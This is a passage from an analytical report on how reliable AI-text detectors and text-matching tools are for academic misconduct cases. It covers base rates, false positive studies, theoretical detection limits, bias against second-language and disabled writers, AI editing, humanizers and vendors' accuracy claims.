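People disagree about whether a percentage alone should ever satisfy a standard of proof. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random is probably a gatecrasher, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that person. A flag is better evidence because it responds to something in the student's own essay. But if a panel convicted on flags alone, and each flag meant a 51% chance of guilt, it would know that nearly half of the students it punished were honest.

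### Which base rate?

Universities rarely know how many of their essays are machine-written. They can estimate it from the share of essays that the detector flags, *r*, if they know its error rates:

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The detector flags 8.9% of all essays in the example where 90% of flags are correct, and 7.8% in the example where half are wrong. In the first example, the formula recovers the base rate of 10%. A dean who knew only that the software flags about 8% of essays could not tell whether a tenth or half of the flags were wrong.

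The university also cannot safely take *f* from a test on other texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark. At that threshold, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine-written text online.

The probability that a flag is correct also depends on which group the student is placed in. In Isley and colleagues' data for 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for the international group. If the rate is no higher, a flag on an international applicant's essay is more likely to be correct. But a university that reasoned this way would convict international students on less evidence than domestic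 ones. Even if the statistics are sound, it is unfair to treat a student as more suspect because of what others in her group did.

A higher base rate of AI use makes a flag more likely to be correct, but it doesn't lower an honest student's chance of being flagged. If half of all students used AI, only 50 of the 4,050 flags in the table would be wrong, because there would be fewer honest students to flag. Lena, the student in the invented case, would still face a 1% chance of a false flag on each essay. She might be worse off, since a panel that has found nearly every flag correct will be less likely to believe her denial.

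### The risk over many essays

If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one false flag. If the chance per essay is 4%, this rises to about 71%.

A detector's errors on one student's essays may not be independent, because she keeps the same writing style and often writes in the same genres. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors produced especially many false positives on literature reviews, presumably because their formal, formulaic style resembles that of a language model. A student whose discipline requires such reviews every term faces that risk repeatedly.

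A rough check of Isley and colleagues' data suggests that false flags fell almost at random among applicants. Each applicant wrote five essays, and those who applied in 2020 could not have used ChatGPT. On its loosest setting, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays and at least one essay from 6.4% of the 2020 applicants. The share of applicants flagged would have been about 6.8% if the errors were independent, and close to 1.4% if the same few people had drawn all the flags. The essays were 250 to 500 words long and written for one program, so the result may not hold for a whole degree's coursework.

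If false flags are not independent, the risk could fall more heavily on some students. Suppose 10% of students have a style that gives them a 5.5% chance of a false flag per essay, while the others have a 0.5% chance. The average is still 1%. Over 30 essays, 82% of the first group and 14% of the others would receive at least one false flag, or about 21% of all students. That is fewer than the 26% expected if every essay had an independent 1% chance, but some students would be flagged repeatedly.

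Repeated flags can mislead a panel because they look like a pattern of cheating. If every honest student had a 1% risk of a false flag per essay, only about 0.3% of them would collect three or more in 30 essays, and a panel could reasonably regard a third flag as strong evidence. But an honest student with a 5.5% risk per essay has a 23% chance of collecting that many. The panel cannot tell from the flags alone whether a student has cheated repeatedly or writes honestly in a style that the detector often flags by mistake.

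### Why a second detector may add little

An instructor might run flagged essays through a second detector. Suppose it has the same error rates as the one that produced the 800 correct and 90 false flags, and the two detectors' errors are independent. The second detector would confirm 640 of the correct flags and only about one of the false ones, so a double flag would be almost conclusive. If it still confirmed 640 correct flags but repeated half of the false ones, 45 honest students would be flagged twice, and about 93% of double flags would be correct. A near copy of the first detector would repeat almost every flag, right or wrong, so only about 90% of double flags would be correct, the same as with one detector.

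Detectors that rely on the same feature of the text are likely to make the same errors. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have flagged the same essay in at most about three cases, but they did so in 18. Those 18 essays were unusually predictable to a language model, and several early detectors used predictability directly or indirectly.

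Visokay and colleagues found that two detectors can err independently. One was an open model from the company Pangram, trained on labelled examples, and the other, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

They also tried Pangram's commercial detector but left it out of their main analysis, because it tended to miss the same machine-written texts as the open model and would have "count[ed] the same evidence twice". But the commercial detector flagged none of the 1,593 human pages that the open model had wrongly flagged, and on a benchmark of machine-written text it missed only 4% of the texts the open model had caught. A clean result from the commercial detector would therefore have been strong evidence in favour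 of someone the open model had flagged. An instructor who doesn't know how two detectors' errors overlap cannot tell how much weight to give their agreement or disagreement.

### The overlap between human and machine text

The overlap that rules out a perfect detector also limits how good an imperfect one can be. Total variation distance, the usual measure of how far apart two sources are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

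Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that, for any detector, the detection rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between machine and human text. A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. Its detection rate is the probability that the machine produces a text in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person does. The total variation distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible sets, so no detector can have a larger one.

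A simple example shows the limit on how well a detector can separate human from machine text. Suppose every essay is plain, ordinary or idiosyncratic. People write the three kinds 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and a machine writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A detector that flags only plain essays flags 60% of machine text and 20% of human text, a gap of 40 percentage points. One that also flags ordinary essays flags 90% of machine text and 50% of human text, which is the same gap. No other choice of which kinds to flag gives a larger gap, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4.

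A detector can therefore catch 80% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text only if the distance is at least 0.79. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that with an overlap of just 11% (a distance of 0.89), no detector can catch more than 90% of machine text while flagging less than 1% of human text.

They also argue that detection will get harder as language models learn to imitate people more closely, but their evidence is thin. In one experiment, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the distance between the two fell as the models grew. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. This grouping discards most of the information in the text and can only make the estimated distance smaller.

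Better models also don't necessarily write more like people, since developers train them to be helpful assistants, not to write like the average person. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) tested detectors built for essays on two prompts from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Detectors trained on essays from older GPT models were poor at recognising GPT-5 essays, but one trained on essays from all seven models in the study recognised each model's essays very well. The test was small, with 100 human and 100 machine essays per model, but it shows that a newer model's essays can be harder for an old detector to recognise even when they aren't close to human writing.

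The limit does not by itself show that real detectors are bad. Nobody can calculate the distance between human and AI writing for student essays, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible essay. Tests can, however, establish a minimum. If a detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text on a fair sample, the distance for that kind of text must be at least about 0.79.

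### Do longer texts solve the problem?

The distance between human and machine writing depends on how much text the detector receives. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough samples. In the toy case, two independent essays from the same source raise the distance from 0.40 to 0.56, and with more samples it approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the original distance, so halving that distance requires about four times as many. In one of their experiments, a simple detector's area under the curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages instead of one.

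The result assumes that all the samples come from the same source. If a student used AI for one of five essays, pooling all five would dilute the evidence. Each sample must also add new information. Sentences on one topic tend to resemble each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues' version of the theorem for dependent samples requires more samples.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the required length for a detector that gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score and averages them. The minimum number of tokens is

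*n* = (1/ρ) × ((*z*₁σ₀ + *z*₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average token scores for human and machine text, σ₀ and σ₁ are their spreads, and ρ is a discount applied because neighbouring tokens are related. *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the error rates one will accept, and are about 2.33 and 0.84 for 80% detection with 1% false positives. In Janga and Zhan's simulation, with averages of 0 and 0.25, spreads of 1 and ρ of 0.54, the detector needs 298 tokens.

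Average scores vary more for short texts, so a threshold that suits long essays can fail on short ones. If human text has the same average score at every length, a threshold that gives 1% false positives at 200 tokens gives 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. With some real detectors, the average score for human text is lower in short passages, and the detector then misses more machine text instead. Janga and Zhan recommend that software return "insufficient evidence" when a text is too short, much as Turnitin refuses to process documents below its minimum length.

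More text can even harm a student whose style is unusual. As an essay gets longer, its average score settles near the writer's own average, which may differ from other people's. We can add to the simulation a student whose tokens average 0.2, close to the machine's 0.25, and let the developer adjust the threshold so that typical writers face a 1% false positive rate at every length. The detector would falsely flag this student 40% of the time at 200 tokens and 99% of the time at 1,000 tokens. The longer text gives a more precise measure of her style, but the score doesn't show that this style is normal for her.

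### Does a diverse student body create its own limit?

Garland (2026) argues from this difficulty in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Sadasivan and colleagues compare machine text with a single known source of human text, but a university has thousands of students who write differently, and it usually does not know how the student in question writes. Garland concludes that this diversity limits detectors even if language models stop improving, and that better engineering cannot remove the limit. Garland's three results all apply to detectors that see only a single text.

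- If a share *s* of students write within distance δ of the machine, a detector with detection rate *d* has an average false positive rate of at least *s* × (*d* − δ).
- If no student may face a false positive rate above *a*, the detection rate cannot exceed *a* plus the distance between the machine and the student closest to it.
- For any group of students, the average false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between the machine and the group's pooled writing.

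The proofs apply the total variation limit to each student or group and, for the average, add up the results. In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the machine's. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must then have an average false positive rate of at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, which is 750 false flags per 10,000 honest essays. If the university capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, and the closest student was at 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of machine text.

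The mathematics is correct, but the example requires a tenth of all students to write almost exactly like the machine. At a distance of 0.05, even an ideal detector with complete information about how a student and the machine write would be right only 52.5% of the time on an even mix of their texts. Garland says the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them.

Garland nevertheless argues that distances below 0.1 are plausible for people writing in a second language on narrowly defined tasks. Garland bases this partly on an estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 for human and machine text as a whole, treating it as an upper bound for the students whose writing is closest to the machine's. But the paper's appendix shows that the distance for pooled writing is never larger than the average distance for individuals. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on that average and sets no upper bound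 for any one student.

Suppose one student, Ana, always writes plainly, another, Ben, always writes ornately, and a machine does each half of the time. Each student's writing is at a distance of 0.5 from the machine's, but their pooled writing has the same mix of plain and ornate essays as the machine's. If a detector doesn't know which student submitted an essay, it can flag either plain essays, including all of Ana's, or ornate ones, including all of Ben's. Either way it flags half of the machine's essays and half of the students', which is no better than chance.

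Diversity among students can severely limit a detector even when no individual student's writing is close to machine text. Garland's result for groups accounts for this, but the two results based on individual distances may not. The limit's practical importance depends on whether the pooled writing of real student groups is close to machine text.

A poor detector can have a high false positive rate even when human and machine text differ greatly, so a high rate does not prove that the two are too similar to tell apart. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors on human-written academic texts and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. This range suggests large differences between detectors rather than a limit they all share. However, the comparison included no machine text, and a detector can avoid false positives by flagging almost nothing.

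Some evidence suggests that the limit is loose for certain tasks. Hao cites large studies of GRE essays in which carefully developed detectors showed no bias against non-native English speakers, and Schnell reports that one of those studies separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. This would be possible only if the human essays, taken together, differed greatly from ChatGPT's. Isley and colleagues' false positive rate of 1.4% is also hard to reconcile with Garland's illustrative 7.5% if GPTZero catches 80% of machine-written admissions essays, but their data cannot confirm that it does. A detector built for one standardised test also has an easier task than one that a university uses for laboratory reports, reflective diaries and dissertations.

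Garland's argument therefore shows how a limit could arise, but not that it is large at any particular university. It still gives universities good reason to distrust a single average error rate. Garland recommends running the detector on essays known to be human-written, separately for each student group and type of assignment. This measures the false positive rate without estimating a distance.

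### Machine-like wording, machine origin and a broken rule

Even a perfect estimate of whether a machine wrote the text would not prove that the student broke a rule. Machine-like wording, machine origin and a broken rule each need separate evidence.

In Liang and colleagues' test, detectors responded to the wording of essays rather than to who wrote them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the 91 human essays, the average share that detectors flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though the essays now contained more machine-written text.

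Whether AI wrote a text is often a matter of degree. Schnell describes one writer who asks AI only to correct grammar, another who writes every sentence from an AI outline, and a third who rebuilds each paragraph of an AI draft. Anyone who trains a detector has to decide which of these count as "AI", and the university may decide differently. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of a sample of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. It calls these flag rates rather than false positive rates because some of the researchers may have used AI without saying so.

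GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human drafts that AI has rewritten. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited all use of generative AI, so such rewriting broke its rules, but some courses would allow it. A student can also break the rules without using AI, for example by paying someone to write the essay.

This can change whether a flag meets the standard of proof. In the example with 800 correct and 90 false flags, if a quarter of the machine-written essays came from editing that the course allowed, only 600 of the 890 flagged students broke a rule, which is 67% instead of 90%. In the example with 400 correct and 380 false flags, the share falls from 51% to 38%, so a flag alone no longer makes misconduct more likely than not. A better detector could reduce the 380 false flags, but it could not show which of the other 400 students had permission.

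## Controlled tests of detector error rates

Researchers measure how often a detector is wrong by running it on texts whose origin they know. Most use human texts from before ChatGPT's release and have language models write the rest. Text-matching software is harder to score this way because people disagree more about what a match means than about whether it exists.

### Text-matching software

Foltýnek and colleagues (2020) compared text-matching systems using documents prepared by researchers from seven countries. Some documents drew on one source and others on several. The researchers copied some passages word for word and disguised others with synonyms, paraphrase or translation. The systems did best on verbatim copies and found few translated passages. No system found all the plagiarism, and some highlighted material that was not plagiarised.

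Text-matching software fails when it misses a copied passage, but when it highlights an innocent one, the words usually do match the source and only the suspicion is wrong. Such matches include quotations, references, set phrases found in thousands of papers, and templates that a whole class fills in.

It is hard to give text-matching software a single false positive rate because the rate depends on the assignment and the settings. Suppose a chemistry instructor hands out a 250-word template and each student adds 750 words. Once a few reports are in the database, every honest report will score about 25%. If the university flags everything above 20%, the false positive rate in that course is 100%. If the instructor excludes the template, the same software's rate falls to nearly zero.

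Hao describes a newer kind of text matching for exams with a few fixed questions. Examiners generate a pool of AI essays, perhaps 200 per question, and compare each candidate's essay with the pool. Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, built such a tool with a colleague and calls its results promising, but gives no error rates. In the example Hao prints, the candidate and the AI both write that beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions. The candidate introduces this as "the given statement", so a reviewer comparing the two essays can see that at least part of the overlap comes from the exam question.

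### The AI detectors of 2023

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is still a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Schnell adds that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. An instructor who tried all seven and acted on any flag would have accused almost everyone. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) points out that the same detectors were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

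Other tests from that time found the opposite problem, in which detectors mistook machine text for human writing. Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), ran 14 tools, including Turnitin, on 54 documents. None reached 80% accuracy on the team's main measure, only five exceeded 70%, and most of the errors were of this kind. On average, the tools recognised 96% of the human documents and 74% of those from ChatGPT, but only 42% of the ChatGPT documents after a person made small changes to them.

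*On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found a similar pattern in research abstracts. GPTZero correctly identified 98.1% of the human-written abstracts but only 24.3% of those involving ChatGPT. Its detection rate fell from 42.5% to 8.1% as the researchers gave ChatGPT more of the original material. ZeroGPT, an unrelated product with a similar name, detected between 5% and about 25% of the computer science and physics abstracts that ChatGPT had completed or polished.

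The 61% figure came from a small set of short exam essays with plain vocabulary, and from detectors that relied heavily on how predictable the text was, so even in 2023 it did not describe detectors in general. It showed that a detector could be nearly useless for one group of writers while performing well on another.

### Newer detectors on human writing

More recent tests of the leading commercial detectors have found far fewer false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai, on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. The passages included news, blog posts, product and restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

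Jabarian and Imas first set each detector's threshold separately for each genre, at the value that best separated human from machine texts. Pangram's threshold was 0.0077 for Amazon reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university cannot tune a detector this way because it doesn't know in advance which essays are honest, so the resulting error rates are closer to a detector's best possible performance than to what an instructor would see. However, Pangram also performed well on medium and long passages when the researchers tried other thresholds.

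Epoch AI, a research group, avoided this problem by using each detector's own verdict at its default setting. It tested the versions available in June 2026. Its human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a smaller check on 200 human-written texts from RAID, a public benchmark that includes research abstracts, news articles, Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts.

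The other two tests used academic writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* included 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Isley and colleagues used the texts closest to student work, admissions essays submitted to one master's program from 2020 to 2022. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few applicants might have used it, but the researchers reasonably assumed that hardly anyone did.

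The table gives the share of human texts that each detector labelled as AI. For Jabarian and Imas, it shows the range across genres. For Isley and colleagues, it shows the range across years and counts only "AI" labels, and for GPTZero only those with high confidence.

| Test | Human texts | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–2.4% | 0–0.8% | 0–2.2% |
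| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 benchmark texts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 research abstracts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% | Not tested |

These results are much better than those of 2023, but the true error rate can be above zero even when a small sample contains no errors. If a detector makes no mistakes on 306 independent texts, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The limit is 1.5% for 200 texts and 0.6% for 495.

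Epoch AI's passages are also not independent, because each author contributed five. If a detector's errors depend on a writer's style, the sample effectively tests only 99 styles. Pangram and GPTZero misclassified none of them, so it is unlikely that more than about 3% of similar writers have a style that the detector consistently misclassifies. But these were professional and well-known authors, and inexperienced students may write with less variety.

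False positive rates were higher when Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" results. Pangram's rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays, depending on the year, and GPTZero's to between 1.0% and 1.6% when they counted "mixed" results at any confidence level. Each applicant wrote several essays, so the share of applicants affected was higher. In 2022, Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants. Almost all of these applicants were honest, but an admissions office that treated both labels as evidence of cheating would have suspected them.

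Small differences in how someone prepares a file can also change the result. Before their final analysis, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks that a document converter had left in the text. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of those from all six years, including 865 that changed from AI to non-AI. The researchers considered the overall effect small, but a changed label could decide whether an individual student faces a case. An instructor who pastes in an essay with the assignment question still at the top may not think of the question as part of the text being tested.

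### What vendors claim

None of the five tests in the table included Turnitin. When the company launched its detector in 2023, it put the false positive rate at about 1%, and it now aims to keep the rate below that. According to Do, Vanderbilt University applied the launch figure to the roughly 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in a year and estimated 750 false flags. Vanderbilt considered that rate unacceptable, but its estimate relies on Turnitin's own figure, so it isn't independent evidence of the detector's accuracy.

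In *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, Grundy cites a different Turnitin figure, a 4% false positive rate for sentences, as a sign that much honest work could be mislabelled. But this rate doesn't give the share of honest essays that would be flagged. In an honest essay of 80 sentences, a 4% error rate would mislabel about three. The essay would score 4%, which the instructor would see only as an asterisk. Turnitin starts to show a number at 20%, and to reach that it would have to mislabel 16 of the 80 sentences. That is more likely if something about the writer's style affects the whole essay than if the errors are scattered at random.

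Independent tests of Turnitin have given mixed results. Grundy, citing a law firm's article, reports that Temple University found the detector 77% accurate at spotting AI text, with 7% of human writing wrongly flagged. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a more recent test by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also runs an AI company. Atamhenwan submitted 81 sample essays ranging from fully human to fully AI-written, and Turnitin gave no AI score to any of the fully human ones.

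Atamhenwan's test is too small to confirm Turnitin's claim of a false positive rate below 1%. Even if all 81 essays had been written by humans, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of human essays would have had about an 8% chance of flagging none of them. To support a claim of under 1% with the usual 95% confidence, a test would need about 300 human-written essays with no false flags. Another study that Do mentions found no false positives in 160 real student assignments, which is encouraging, but the sample is still too small.

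In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin's score was often too high for essays in which AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low for those in which it had written 70% to 100%. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that scores still rose with the amount of AI text and that real submissions might differ from a small set of artificial mixtures. Both points are fair, but neither helps a panel that wants to base its penalty on the percentage, because the score may exaggerate a minor offence and understate a serious one.

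*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* lists several stronger claims from other vendors. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero advertises 99.76% average accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.08%. The independent results for unmodified text are fairly close to these numbers. Isley and colleagues' test is the only one in the table with enough texts to distinguish 0.08% from 0.3%. It put GPTZero's false positive rate between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on the year.

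Vendors' tests of their competitors deserve more caution. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) ranked Pangram's own product first and reported that GPTZero missed 10.02% of AI text and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24% of human text. A year later, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed at most 7% in any genre and that Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 2.2%. The competitors may have improved in the meantime, and Jabarian and Imas had tuned the thresholds in every detector's favour. They still ranked Pangram first, so the vendor's ranking seems to have been right, but its estimate of its lead seems less reliable.

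### The dispute over second-language writers

Liang and colleagues' result led many people to conclude that AI detectors discriminate against non-native English speakers. Grundy uses the study to argue that detectors disproportionately target them, and Do writes that false positives are worst for students who learned English later. Hao thinks the reaction went too far, because Liang's sample was small and larger studies of exam essays found no such bias. Hao co-wrote those larger studies, which tested detectors made for one type of exam.

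Isley and colleagues provide the strongest independent evidence for Hao's position. In essays written before ChatGPT, they found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who submitted scores from TOEFL or IELTS, the main English tests. Unlike the ETS studies, theirs used GPTZero, a commercial detector that any instructor can buy. But GPTZero wrongly flagged so few essays as AI-written that there were few errors to compare between groups. The applicants were also seeking places on a competitive program and had good reason to spend weeks polishing their essays. A first-year student writing in a third language the night before a deadline may have more in common with Liang's writers.

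Comparisons between groups have another weakness, because native and non-native writers often differ in age, topic and type of assignment as well as language. *Style as a Confound* avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. Wordvice, an English-language academic editing company that employs one of the study's three authors, supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, along with versions corrected by its native-speaking editors. The topic and author stayed the same within each pair, so any change in the score came from the editing.

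Professional editing reduced false positives for some detectors and increased them for others, which would not happen if detectors simply penalised second-language English. Among manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities, flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. Editing changed the scores of only seven of the 13 detectors by a practically significant amount, and heavier editing tended to change the scores more.

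The study tested free research detectors, not the products that universities license, and included no native-speaking authors for comparison. Still, its results make a general rule about language background hard to defend. One detector may misclassify a second-language writer's plain sentences, while another may misclassify the same sentences after an editor has smoothed them. The evidence for bias is strong for the detectors of 2023 but weak for current commercial detectors on polished essays. There is too little independent evidence to tell whether Turnitin is biased on ordinary coursework.

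### Disabled and neurodivergent writers

Much less is known about students with disabilities, because none of these tests reports separate error rates for dyslexic, autistic or otherwise disabled writers. Some of them may plausibly receive more false flags, for example because they prefer regular sentence structures or repeat key terms, but there is no direct evidence of this. A fair test would need a large sample of work that disabled students wrote under observation or before ChatGPT's release, used with their consent.

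For some of these students, the greater risk may come from software they need to write. Grundy, who is dyslexic, acknowledges using Microsoft Word and Grammarly to draft and edit the article on unfair investigations, and says it would be unreadable without them. Both tools now include AI features. A student who depends on similar tools, perhaps with the university's formal approval, may submit her own work with machine-written phrasing in it. What happens to her depends on how a detector treats AI editing, which researchers have measured.

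### When AI edits a person's draft

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* has the clearest experiment on AI editing. In addition to the 306 older abstracts, it used 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each one. It rewrote the abstract without the article, rewrote it with the full article as context, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers ran Pangram and GPTZero on every version before and after putting it through a humanizer, and counted any score of 0.5 or higher as a flag.

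| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New, from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

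Whether these flags are errors depends on how the researcher labels each text in advance. The study used proxy labels, which are assumed rather than verified, and treated the originals as human and the Gemini versions as AI. By those labels, Pangram correctly flagged 80.1% of the rewritten recent abstracts and missed 19.9%. If a rewritten abstract is still considered the author's work because the findings and argument are hers, the same 80.1% is the share of authors who would be flagged for having their prose polished. Which interpretation applies depends on what help the rules permit.

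The study describes this rewriting as a stand-in for assistance that follows the guidelines, and concludes that honest editing carries more risk of punishment than evasion does. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. The researchers prompted Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, but did not restrict it to correcting grammar, as the paper acknowledges. Many courses that allow a grammar checker would forbid a full rewrite. The high flag rates for text rephrased by a model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for student writing in which a model has only corrected the punctuation.

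*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested smaller amounts of editing on Arabic news articles. Originality.ai correctly classified 92% of unedited human articles as human and wrongly flagged the other 8%. After GPT-4o had polished the articles at the lightest setting, 10%, it classified only 23% as human. Light edits by Claude 4 Sonnet made little difference, so whether a student is flagged could depend on which assistant she used for the same permitted task. A separate test would be needed to show whether this also happens in English, since detectors have usually been trained on more English text.

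Some of the original authors of the 2023 to 2025 abstracts may have used AI, so flags on the unedited versions are not proven errors either. Yet the paper compares these flag rates with vendors' claims of less than 1% false positives, as if every flag were a false positive. Only the older abstracts were certainly written by humans, and both detectors made no errors on those.

The differences between fields point towards real AI use, though they don't prove it. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. If it mistook theologians' usual prose for AI text, it should also have flagged some theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists, especially to write in a second language. But scholars' own writing may also have changed, as people who read a lot of AI text pick up its phrases. If so,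 a detector could make more mistakes on current writing than on older texts. Nearly all the low false positive rates come from tests on pre-2022 writing, which cannot rule this out.

### AI text that detectors miss

Current detectors catch most text that a model writes from a simple instruction. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram missed at most 2% in any combination of genre and model, Originality.ai at most 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. The three detectors that Epoch AI tested missed between zero and two of 297 such passages, even though newer models wrote them.

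Detectors miss more AI-generated text when the model imitates a particular person. Epoch AI had each model write in the style of one of its 99 human authors. Pangram then missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the miss rates were between 24% and 29%. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, but that figure is based on only 33 texts. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

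Results for humanizers conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's miss rate stayed low after a humanizer rewrote the AI text, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported that Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of humanized AI text. The two studies used different humanizers, about a year apart, on different kinds of text, so both could be correct. The second study did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense, and a student who submitted garbled text might lose marks or attract suspicion. Kelly (2025), in *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, reported that Turnitin had updated its detector to recognise text from such tools, but the announcement included no error rates.

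The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, concludes that detectors usually miss AI text more often than they flag human text. If most students who conceal their AI use go undetected, reviewers will mainly see students who submitted unaltered AI text, students who used AI to polish their own drafts, and some honest students. Only the first group clearly broke the rules under every policy, so the flagged cases are not necessarily the serious ones.

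### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all detectors as one technology. *Style as a Confound* tested several detectors on the same human-written manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Four older methods based on word predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. The researchers ran every detector with its published settings. Rates near 100% suggest that those settings didn't suit academic prose at all, so the results for the four older methods are weak evidence about the products that universities buy.

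Some instructors skip detectors and ask a chatbot whether a student used AI, which is far less reliable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* included OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano model as a comparison, and it flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. A larger model might do better, but Hao warns that this method produces many false positives and false negatives. A test that averages results from a chatbot and a trained detector will understate the accuracy of good software and overstate the accuracy of chatbots.

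Even the leading detectors disagree on some texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. The researchers could not tell which label was right because they did not know how the journalists had written the articles. Both detectors almost never flag old human texts, so they probably disagree because they differ in how much AI editing triggers a flag or because GPTZero misses some AI texts.

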